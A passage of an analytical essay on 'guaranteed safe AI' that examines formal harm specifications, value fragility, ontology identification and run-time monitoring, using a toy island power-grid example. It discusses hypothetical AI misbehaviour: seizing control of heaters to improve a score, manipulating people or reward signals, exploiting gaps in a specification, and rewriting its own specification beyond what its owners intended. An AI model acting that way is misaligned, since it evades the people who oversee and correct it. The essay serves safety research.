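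But rowhammer didn't require new physics. The mistake was in simplifying electromagnetism to an ideal memory cell, and most engineering depends on such simplifications. One critic of Omohundro's argument pointed out that a person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead combine rough approximations with measurements, and build in large margins for whatever they have missed. Tegmark and Omohundro list the need to "quantify and bound errors" in such approximations as one of their challenges for future research.

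Dalrymple and colleagues also concede in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. Toxicity depends on what human cells contain, which people have to learn from observation. They propose to infer the missing facts from data and to allow cautiously for what remains unknown, so Dickson was wrong to complain that they offered no solution. But a model that allows for every unknown fact about human cells might have to treat almost any new molecule as a possible poison.

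Ammann now claims less than some of the programme's founders did. She thinks guaranteed safe AI best suits domains that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots. She is also targeting AI that is "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico" (by computation alone). The superintelligent adversary in Tegmark's 2023 talk might well exceed that limit.

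### The lock that nobody can pick

In *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a much smaller test, which is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Researchers would build a formal model of locks and the ways to pick them, then use AI to find a design that resists all of those methods. In today's locks, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is right, and lock-pickers exploit this. Omohundro's promising idea is to separate the two functions so that nothing an attacker can reach contains information about the correct key.

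Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet against it. Omohundro declined. He said he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would, and that he saw no huge barriers to them. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both produced a verified design that rules out mechanical picking and made at least three copies of the lock. Otherwise, Goldhaber wins if experts have tried and failed to pick one of the locks by the end of 2027.

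Others in the discussion asked what counts as picking, since an attacker might use a device that looks like a key but can sense pressure and change shape. Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, which means that even for a lock, someone has to decide in advance what an attacker might try.

Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the six months he had allowed for one. He needed a chance of about 9% to break even at the bet's odds. The lack of attempts is only weak evidence that the lock is impossible, since there may be little money in making one. Meanwhile, verified software was advancing quickly. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI could write programs with proofs of their correctness in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification.

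## Is harm easier to specify than human values?

The requirement for an unpickable lock fits in one sentence, because the lock only has to open with its own key and nothing else. Yudkowsky thought the requirement for a superintelligence would have to cover everything people care about, making it close to the longest anyone could write. Dalrymple hopes it will be enough, at least for a while, to specify what mustn't go wrong. If he is right, guaranteed safe AI avoids having to specify human values, which may have been the hardest part of Friendly AI.

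### Why one omission could ruin the future

The classic argument for giving an AI all human values is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to repeat the same thing. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything real, would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either.

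The underlying problem is that an optimiser gains nothing by sparing what its goal leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI divides 100 units of resources among ten things people care about, and its score is the sum of the square roots of the amounts given to the things in its goal. If the goal includes all ten, the AI gives each 10 units. If the goal omits one, the AI gives that one nothing and each of the others about 11.1 units, which scores only about 5% higher than giving those nine 10 units each. But if people need all ten for a life worth living, the result is worthless to them even though the goal included nine.

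Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would judge endless repetition by its own goal and needn't find it pointless, since human boredom is a peculiar product of evolution. Most optimisers would explore only while exploring improved their results, then settle on the best option they had found. He claims that leaving any one of several human values out of the goal would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

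The argument assumes that the AI controls nearly everything and always gains at least a little from taking more, which is why it takes even the last unit from the tenth thing in the example. An AI with less power, or with a goal it could fully achieve, might leave most of the omitted values intact.

Nobody could list all these values, so Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which would make a list unnecessary. The AI would study people to work out what they would want if they knew more, and would discover the importance of boredom even if every programmer had forgotten it. But the designers would still have to define whose wishes count, what it means to know more, and when two people's extrapolated wishes agree. A mistake in one of those definitions could do as much damage as a missing value.

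### Specifying the absence of catastrophe

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) begins with the fragility of value. He proposes that people specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify value. He considers this easier than defining anything like extrapolated volition, which could wait.

He had named the assumption behind this plan in his 2022 post. According to the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis", there is a set of features of the world's future course that people can understand, and keeping all of them in order makes humanity's survival very likely. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.) Dalrymple looks for a property Q that lies between two others:

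everything that extrapolated volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ nobody kills everyone

So any future that people would fully endorse on reflection has Q, and any future with Q avoids extinction. The moral gap between those two standards is enormous, and he thinks some fairly simple property plausibly lies within it.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, relays his analogy with hearing. One can protect people's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music or having the taste to choose what to play.

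Dalrymple's main candidate for Q concerns boundaries. A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary around a system, and the inside and outside affect each other only through it. A person's skin and senses are a rough example. If an AI had to keep such boundaries intact, it could not injure people, and it might be able to protect them from violence and pandemics. It probably couldn't protect them from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing it. Dalrymple accepts this limitation, so he is asking for much less than Yudkowsky did.

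He doesn't think the absence of catastrophe is easy to specify either. Most of the work would go into connecting concepts like "injury" to the physical mechanisms that an AI can influence.

The plan is also temporary. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They warn that relying on an incomplete specification for decades could be risky if the AI is changing the world. Dalrymple wrote that something like full value learning will be needed in the long run, or humanity will waste most of what the future could offer. Value loading is also the top level on the 2024 paper's scale of specifications, so by that ranking the old ideal would still provide the most safety if anyone could achieve it.

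### A requirement that an AI can satisfy completely

A narrow goal would be no safer than a broad one if the AI pursued it without limit, so Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, like the island town's 2% limit on overloads. Dalrymple explains in the 2023 list why a yes-or-no measure of success isn't enough.

Suppose the town tells an AI only to make a cable overload as unlikely as possible. The cautious controller has at least a 98.56% chance of avoiding one. An AI could always raise that chance a little by gaining more control, for example over the residents' heaters or the mainland power station. Dalrymple would therefore cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. The cautious controller already exceeds that, so more control would not raise its score.

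A cap removes the reward for seizing control but doesn't forbid it, and the easiest plan to find might still involve switching off heaters. Dalrymple would add a penalty for moving the world away from the status quo, meaning what would happen if no powerful AI did anything. But an AI could reduce this penalty by forcing people to behave as forecast, perhaps by making everyone cook dinner at the predicted time. To address this, he would include Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour in the world model. If the model allows for many ways people might behave, there is no single forecast to enforce, and he expects that the AI would do best by leaving people alone.

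He would also score the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions. If only the final state counted, the AI could score well whatever it did to get there. A shutdown timer would limit the benefits of gaining power, since the AI would have to use that power before time ran out.

These measures respond to Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on the AI always wanting more. But the list gives only reasons to expect the measures to work together, with no proof or worked example, and some of them exist only to correct the side effects of others.

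### What counts as harm?

The 2024 paper includes a formal definition of harm that could go into a specification. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who contributed to the paper, had developed the definition with two colleagues. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) explains that philosophers had tried for years to define harm and run into so many counterexamples that one of them proposed giving up the concept.

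The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they affect one another. To find out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, one changes the value of that action and recalculates everything that depends on it. Each outcome *o* has a utility u(*o*) between 0 and 1 for the person concerned. The model also includes a default utility *d*, which represents how well off that person should normally expect to be. In the 2024 paper's simplified version, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

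1. The actual outcome is worse than the default: u(*o*) < *d*.
2. Some alternative action would have led to an outcome *o*′ that is better for that person: u(*o*) < u(*o*′).

For example, the island town's thrifty controller doesn't recharge the batteries until night. One evening, the demand levels are peak, ordinary, peak and peak, in that order.

| Hour | Demand | Units left by the thrifty controller | Units left by the cautious controller |
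|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Peak | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Peak | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Peak | Overload | 0 |

Let a blackout have utility 0 and an evening with power have utility 1. Suppose the residents are entitled to expect power, so the default is 1. The blackout is worse than the default, and recharging in the second hour would have prevented it, so the thrifty controller harmed the residents. If the evening had begun with three peak hours in a row, the cable would have overloaded whatever the controller did, and the blackout would count as bad luck under the definition. With a 20% chance of a peak in each hour, the thrifty controller overloads the cable on 2.72% of evenings, but it does harm only on the 1.28% of evenings when it could have avoided the overload.

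Now suppose the town bought the batteries only last month. Until then, every peak hour caused a blackout, and the residents regard any improvement as a bonus. The default for an evening with a peak hour is now a blackout, with utility 0. The thrifty controller's blackout is no worse than that, so it doesn't meet the first condition for harm, and the controller failed to help but harmed nobody. The demand, the batteries and the blackout are the same as before, and only the default has changed.

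In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They also think that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia may be disagreeing about the default. They offer no general method for choosing the default and consider this flexibility an advantage. That is reasonable for a tool that helps people analyse their disagreements, but a verifier needs one number, or at least an agreed set of them, before it can check anything.

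### Different comparisons, different victims

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a rival account, which compares what an agent did with a default action instead of a default level of welfare. This avoids having to decide what people are entitled to expect. ARIA's sample specification takes this approach, with doing nothing as the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never cause harm. For instance, if following clinical guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and prescribes a drug that triggers a rare and terrible allergic reaction would count as having done no harm.

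In a more troubling example, a military drone finds two camps close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees instead of the rebels. The refugees would have died anyway, so a comparison with doing nothing doesn't count their deaths as harm. Under ARIA's formula, their deaths would not add to the probability limited by the specification.

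The full definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* handles such cases with a more careful account of causation, which lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the action. The rebels didn't kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If we hold that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone hadn't bombed them. The simplified version in the 2024 paper leaves this step out, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in general terms.

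The two versions can also give different verdicts about a self-driving car. Beckers and colleagues describe a car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, slightly injuring its driver, Bob. He would have been injured much more if the car had done nothing. Under the simplified version, the car did not harm Bob, because the alternative was worse. Under the full definition, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If that option belongs in the model and Bob is right about what he would have done, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the modeler includes, as well as on the default.

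The definition would also be difficult to apply at scale. Deciding whether an event caused harm is computationally intractable in the worst case. Beckers and colleagues aren't worried, because they expect the relevant models to have few variables. That is plausible for a model of one car crash but much less so for a model of a whole society. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point, but say that using it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

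### Do human values come back in?

Defining harm still requires value judgements, because someone has to choose the default and the utilities, but it requires fewer of them than specifying human values does. An outcome at least as good as the default never counts as harm, so nobody has to decide which of two such outcomes is better. A definition of harm for a power grid has to cover boredom only if the grid could make life so dull that people fall below the default. This is the best reason for thinking that harm is easier to specify than value.

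Specifying some harms seems to require specifying almost all of human values. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list raised the possibility of AI-generated propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. To rule this out, a specification would seem to need to distinguish between persuading people of something right and something wrong. Dalrymple replied that the superintelligence in his plan would make no moral arguments to people. It would only submit a proof that its plan met their specification, and they would do their moral reasoning beforehand, helped by AI systems no smarter than humans. His penalty for departing from the status quo, combined with uncertainty about human behaviour, should steer the search away from plans that rely on propaganda. He conceded that someone could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language.

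The commenter then asked how anyone would define a departure from the status quo. Any useful action has countless small effects on the future. A new water supply, for example, changes where people live and whom they meet. The penalty has to allow such changes while preventing mass manipulation. Which changes matter is a question about values, though a much smaller one than which possible future would be best.

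Specifications also rely on proxies, such as the 80-decibel limit, that are easier to measure than harm. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. For example, if the town defined a blackout as a meter reading of zero, a controller that froze the meters would pass even if the power went out. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning, which makes it harder to believe that a rough specification would be enough.

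The cap on the score removes the incentive to push the measured risk ever lower, but it helps less if the AI is also trying to save money. With a 2% limit on overloads, the AI could act as the cautious controller on a randomly chosen 56.25% of evenings and as the thrifty one on the rest, which would bring the risk to exactly 2% at the lowest cost. A cost-cutting AI will generally use all the freedom that a specification allows, including any its authors left by mistake. This may be why Dalrymple wants the tasks to be bounded too.

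A list of harms will also have gaps. An AI could satisfy a limit on overloads by switching off the town's heaters, leaving people to freeze. The town could add a rule about heaters, but only if someone thought of that danger first. Dalrymple's penalty for departing from the status quo would cover many side effects that nobody had listed. His 2022 plan also includes AI services that look for scenarios that meet every stated requirement but would horrify people. Such a search would probably find the heater problem, but it would be less likely to find a harm that depends on science missing from the world model.

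### Narrow tasks and general assistants

Dalrymple and colleagues address this difficulty mainly by tailoring specifications to the task. Engineers already write formal requirements that robots not collide and that drones stay inside a safe region. A self-driving car could have a "rulebook" that ranks its rules by importance in case they conflict. An AI for medical research could have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be.

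In the 2024 paper's examples, the specifications become less precise as the task gets broader. An AI that translates software between programming languages must produce a program that does the same thing and has no security flaws of certain kinds. A household robot must also make sure that no harm comes to people. An AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate must protect the health of the ecosystem. The last two requirements describe what people want, and most of the work of formalising them remains to be done.

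Harm is even harder to specify for general assistants. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything in the recipient's life, so the verifier would need an extremely detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what an AI should do. This is a fair defence of their programme against its rivals, but it doesn't make the specification easier to write.

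They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Suppose the town can't agree on a default and limits the chance of harm to 1% per evening. The thrifty controller fails if the default is an evening with power, since it then causes harm on 1.28% of evenings, but it passes if the default is life without batteries, since it then causes none. If a controller has to pass under both defaults, the town rejects it. If the town weights the defaults equally and averages the results, the chance of harm is 0.64% and the controller passes. The town can therefore act without agreeing on a default, but it still has to choose between these two rules, and requiring a pass under every specification will block more useful systems as specifications are added.

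### How would anyone know that a specification is right?

Specification is hard even for ordinary software, which is a much easier setting. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable is checking specifications, because only the user knows what they meant. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

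Experts can miss serious faults even in short specifications. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

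An automated check found the fault. It tests whether the specification accepts examples of correct behaviour, then alters the outputs and measures how many of the wrong answers the specification rejects. A limit on the harm an AI adds, compared with doing nothing, has a similar gap, because an AI that does nothing will always satisfy it. Here the gap is deliberate, and Dalrymple's short list of tasks is meant to make the AI useful.

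The same kind of check would be valuable for a specification of harm, but it needs examples of behaviour that the specification should reject. Wrong answers to a programming problem are easy to produce, while catastrophes would have to be imagined or simulated, and people may fail to imagine the most important ones.

Lahiri also reports an experiment with TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for safety, in which AI systems generate cases where two proposed specifications differ. This is promising because people can often recognise harm they couldn't define. They could decide whether a particular blackout wronged the residents without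 first agreeing on a theory of default utility. But the approach would only work if the AI chose its cases honestly.

### Whose idea of harm?

TiCoder has to satisfy one user, whereas a specification for a powerful AI would affect billions of people who disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues would use collective deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable. Kolly and Segerie ask who would take part, how much weight each group would have, and whether future generations would have representatives.

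Dalrymple's 2023 list proposes a way to combine the results. Each party submits its own models and specifications, and a procedure called Nash bargaining searches for a plan that would leave everyone better off than a fallback would. In the fallback, one randomly chosen person dictates what the AI does. The fallback seems fair because everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

Another commenter objected that a few fanatics could dominate the outcome. If 80 people out of eight billion wanted the AI to torture all heretics for as long as possible, the lottery would have only a one in 100 million chance of picking one of them. But a powerful AI could make the result so terrible that everybody else would accept very bad terms to avoid it. The commenter made the same objection to a version of coherent extrapolated volition that uses this lottery as its fallback.

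A specification of harm might help if people agreed on it before the bargaining began and it barred even the winner of the lottery from torturing anyone. But they would need some other method to decide what counts as harm, and the fanatics would presumably want a say in that decision too.

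## What happens to the guarantee when the world model changes?

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm, they would still have to write the specification in terms of a world model, and engineers often revise their models. After a revision, the specification may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. Friendly AI researchers had the same problem with the goals of a single agent and never found a general solution.

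Peter de Blanc, then working with the Singularity Institute, named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what exists. His example is an agent that starts with classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms, its utility function (the rule that gives every state of the world a score) no longer applies to anything.

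Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings keep the same form whatever the agent believes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which only tries to maximise a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world and not the signal, and such an agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. He tried to translate the goal instead.

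### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility is 1 there and 0 at the other three positions. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

His method looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U ∘ φ, which translates a new state into an old one and looks up the old score. The map can also be uncertain, giving a probability for each old state.

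To find a good map, de Blanc adds a second one that goes from the old states to the new, and tests how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a position in the new corridor, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of a step there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the mismatch. The best of ten runs gave this map:

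| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as intended. But the fit is rough even in this small example. If the agent steps right from the middle, the prediction made through the old model gives the true destination a probability of only 36%. If the goal had been to stand at old position 3, the middle of the new corridor would have received a utility of about a half, which nobody chose.

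De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computing for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. Since φ describes every new state as a mixture of old ones, the new state's utility is an average of old utilities. This matters for safety because if the agent discovers something worse than anything in its old model, the translated goal can't score it below the old minimum.

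### The diamond maximiser

MIRI's researchers later called the general problem "ontology identification" and studied it with an imaginary agent. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it is much easier to define than human values. One just counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

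Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains how the definition can still go wrong. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they let the agent consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects, the agent can't conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The agent then tries to make diamond in the world outside the simulation and places no value on diamond in ours.

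A sensible agent would redefine carbon in terms of protons. According to Arbital, nobody had a candidate formula for this step, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The step can also involve a choice of values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make us care about persons.

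One commenter on the article objected that the problem is an artefact of the example, because nobody would seriously propose writing "diamond" into a fixed list of objects. An AI that had learned what a programmer is would presumably adjust the concept as its physics improved. The commenter added that Nick Bostrom seemed to have had the same reaction independently. The objection is persuasive for familiar objects, since chemists didn't lose the concept of carbon when physicists discovered the neutron. It is less persuasive for carbon-14 or chimpanzees, where how people used a word in the past may not settle how they should use it now.

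These cases differ enough to be worth treating separately. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems of differing difficulty. One broad class is changes in the level of detail.

### A cable that fails without overloading

The newer programme has an advantage over de Blanc's agent. Its specification refers to a shared world model that people audit and keep outside the AI system, so the AI can revise its own beliefs without changing what the specification means. But people will sometimes need to revise the shared model too.

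In the island town, "overload" means the cable carries more than 10 MW. Suppose an engineer finds, after a dry summer, that the ground where the cable comes ashore no longer carries heat away well. Three hours in a row at 9 MW (a made-up figure) will now ruin the insulation, even though the load never exceeds the limit. The old model can't represent this danger because it records the demand and the battery charge, but not how long the cable has been running warm.

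The cautious controller turns out to be the dangerous one. Whether it discharges in a peak hour or recharges in an ordinary one, it can bring the load to 9 MW. A peak hour, an ordinary hour and another peak are enough to ruin the cable. The thrifty controller doesn't recharge until night, so it can't keep the cable at 9 MW for more than two hours of the evening. With a 20% chance of a peak in each hour, the risks over four hours are:

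| Controller | Load above 10 MW | Overheating | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.44% | 11.52% | 12.96% |
| Thrifty | 2.72% | 0% | 2.72% |

If the town keeps the old wording, the cautious controller still meets the 2% limit on overloads and the thrifty one still fails it. The proof for the cautious controller is still correct, but it now supports the wrong choice.

De Blanc's method would do better than the old wording here. A ruined cable leaves the town without power, and the only similar state in the old model is an overload, so the map would probably match the ruined cable with an overload. But if overheating only wore the cable out ten years early, the lights would stay on, so the map would match the worn cable with an ordinary safe state and the translated specification would not cover the damage.

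### Which proofs carry over?

Some revisions leave a proof valid because they only add detail. Suppose the engineers divide ordinary hours into mild ones at 7 MW and quiet ones at 6 MW, and find that the chance of a peak in the next hour is 18% after a mild hour and 12% after a quiet one. The old model called both kinds of hour ordinary and allowed for any chance between 10% and 20%, so it already covers everything that can happen in the new model. The bound of 1.44% still holds and doesn't need to be recalculated.

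In other words, the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one. Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as

f # a ⪯ a # g

Here *f* is the detailed model's rule for what happens next, *g* is the simpler model's rule, and *a* links each detailed state to the simpler states that can represent it. The sign # means "followed by", and ⪯ means roughly "allows nothing beyond". So if one takes a step in the detailed model and then simplifies the result, one never gets anything that one couldn't have got by simplifying first and then taking a step in the simpler model. (In their version, each rule gives a single probability distribution. For the town, *g* has to give the whole range.)

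Like de Blanc's method, this relies on a link between the states of two models. But de Blanc looks for the closest match and accepts the remaining error, while a sound abstraction has to allow for every behavior possible in the new model. If the chance of a peak after a mild hour were 23%, the old model would no longer be a sound abstraction and the town would need a new proof.

The condition concerns only how the two models behave. A proof of safety carries over only if every harmful state in the new model corresponds to a state that the old specification counts as harmful. A state with a prematurely worn cable fails this requirement, because it corresponds to an ordinary state with a permitted load in the old model. A computer can check both requirements, but only after somebody has specified which new states are harmful.

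A computer can compare two models only if both are in a language it can process. This is a practical obstacle because different fields use very different kinds of model. Heat in a cable is modeled with a differential equation, whereas the town's first model has seven states and moves in one-hour steps. In an April 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for a common language that could represent both kinds and many others. It would also let users state that one model exactly simulates another, is a sound abstraction of it, or approximates it within a known distance. The last is closest to what de Blanc was doing, and usefully adds a limit on the error.

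Dalrymple calls the framework he wants a "meta-ontology". It would let people and AI systems write and connect lists of the kinds of things in the world, rather than contain one fixed list. He wrote that most of the programme depended on whether this work made progress. In May 2026 the meta-ontology was still an aim, though ARIA had fully funded the work. Ammann compared its most ambitious form to the relational model of 1970, which became the foundation of most modern databases.

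They also want version control, so that a small change to a model requires only a small change to the proofs. Ammann's planned database could reject a change that came without a valid proof, and would recheck only what the change affected. This suits routine updates, such as keeping grid models current as people install solar panels, an application Dalrymple considered in 2024. New panels on one street might affect a small part of a large certificate, but adding heat to the town's model affects the whole certificate, because each of the six working states splits into three, depending on whether the cable has just spent zero, one or two hours at 9 MW.

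The newer programme has a solution for revisions that only add detail to the world model. The old theorem still applies to the new model, and a machine can check a proof of this. Finding that proof may be hard for large models, but the problem is well defined, unlike the one the diamond maximiser poses.

### Who chooses the new meaning?

The town still has to decide whether its specification should now forbid a load above 10 MW, a ruined cable, or any overheating that shortens the cable's life. No controller can bring the combined risk of overload and ruin below 2.72% with the existing batteries, so if the town adds ruin to the specification, it must buy more batteries, accept a higher limit on the risk, or go without a verified controller. It will also be tempted to keep the old definition, because it already has a verified controller for that one.

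The newer programme leaves such choices to the people who audit its models. Ammann expects their work to become more important as machines take over the proofs, because people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For example, a tool might show that the cable can fail in the new model while the specification still holds.

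Arbital's article considers a similar approach, in which the agent asks its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. But the agent would need a definition of "programmer", and that definition could break down just as the definition of "carbon" did. An agent that expected programmers to consist of indivisible atoms might not be able to find any. ARIA's plan is less exposed to this problem because the auditors approve models and specifications from outside, so the AI system doesn't have to recognise the auditors in its own picture of the world.

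The 2024 paper allows learned definitions in specifications, and these could reduce the auditors' work. The town could train a neural network on records of cables that engineers judged to be in danger. The definition of danger would then come from examples instead of a single reading, and might extend to a model that includes temperature. Arbital suggests something similar for diamonds, which the agent might identify as whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

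But if the records include no cable that overheated at a permitted load, the network's output for such a cable is a guess. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more general form of this difficulty. Suppose an AI learned a concept from people's answers to a narrow set of factual questions, and could then judge new cases that depend on human values. One participant asked where the information about those values would have come from, since the answers didn't contain it. Another suggested that it came from assuming the concept had a true boundary. That assumption may be fair for cables in danger, since engineers can wait to see which ones fail, but it is more doubtful for chimpanzees, because no later event will show who was right.

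### When the model changes during operation

All this assumes that people have time to think. A model may also turn out to be wrong while the system is running, and the programme's run-time monitors are meant to detect that.

A monitor can be slow even when it measures the right quantity. Suppose the chance of a peak hour rises to 30%, above the town's assumed range. A standard statistical test that catches this change nine times out of ten, with a 5% rate of false alarms, needs about 155 evening hours of data, or 39 evenings. By then, the cautious controller has an 84% chance of having overloaded the cable at least once. The monitor would give no warning of the dry ground, because demand, load and battery charge would all match the model until the cable failed. A thermometer could have shown the problem, but nobody would have fitted one unless they had already thought of heat.

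When a monitor finds a mismatch, it can hand control to a backup, but it can't supply a better model. If people have to write and approve one, the main system may be offline for days. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that would revise and verify their own world models as they work. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't report a working system.

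Much of the design is cautious. The agent would track how far to trust each part of its model, and collect more data or reject a risky change when its safety margin became too small. In Delgrange's example, an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified despite the model's prediction. One method that Delgrange wants to extend keeps a set of models that fit the data, and accepts a new policy only if it is provably an improvement under all of them.

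Delgrange goes further for cases where the agent meets something really new. If an obstacle blocks the corridor and makes part of the specification unworkable, a language model rewrites the specification and writes a short program as the new world model. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any errors for correction. The agent then uses the checked program to find another route.

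The verifier can establish that the new plan satisfies the rewritten specification, but not that the warehouse's owners would have accepted the rewriting. If the original told the agent to use the main corridor and avoid collisions, the rewritten version might allow any corridor, even though the owners may have chosen the main one to keep the agent away from a store of chemicals. Delgrange acknowledges that specifications may drift and that this could amplify errors, and calls for ways to detect inconsistencies. But a consistent specification can still permit something that the people who wrote it meant to rule out.

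A stricter rule would let an AI revise its world model on its own only if it could prove that a model people had already approved was a sound abstraction of the new one, and that no new kind of harm had appeared. A person would have to approve any change to the specification's meaning. Arbital's article anticipated something like this when it suggested that the problem might be avoidable in practice if programmers could read the updates fast enough, or if most routine updates had a defined relation to the old model.

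That rule would work only if it left people few enough cases to judge. If AI systems proposed 10,000 revisions a day and 99% of them passed automatically, people would still have to judge 100 a day. Those would tend to be the hardest ones, where the approved model had failed in a way that nobody expected. Ammann would like to see tools developed for overseeing work that moves "orders of magnitude faster" than people are used to. Until such tools exist, a system that needs a new definition during an emergency must either wait for its auditors or act on a definition that nobody has approved.

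## Does guaranteed safe AI escape the problem of self-modifying agents?

An AI that revises its world model might also revise itself, or build a better AI to take over its work. An obvious safeguard is to allow this only if the AI can prove the change is safe. Yudkowsky's institute started from this rule and found that a theorem of logic obstructs such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites none of that work, so either its design avoids the difficulty or it overlooks a serious problem.

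### Wanting to keep a goal

Yudkowsky's group wanted an AI to be reflectively stable. According to the wiki article *Vingean reflection*, an agent is reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it wants to think. Such an agent would leave its goals and safeguards alone even if it could rewrite them. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with this research, turns the idea into a test, which most existing decision theories fail. A design fails if an agent built to it would, given the choice, change itself into something that no longer fits the design.

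Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill protects an agent's goal only if the agent can foresee what a modification will do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out the argument for reinforcement learners, which are agents that learn from rewards. In their analysis, the agent must also judge the result by its present goal. If it instead judges each future by whatever goal it will have by then, it can easily get a perfect score by adopting a goal that any outcome satisfies.

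So a well-designed agent would want a trustworthy successor. The harder problem is how it could know that a particular successor is trustworthy.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

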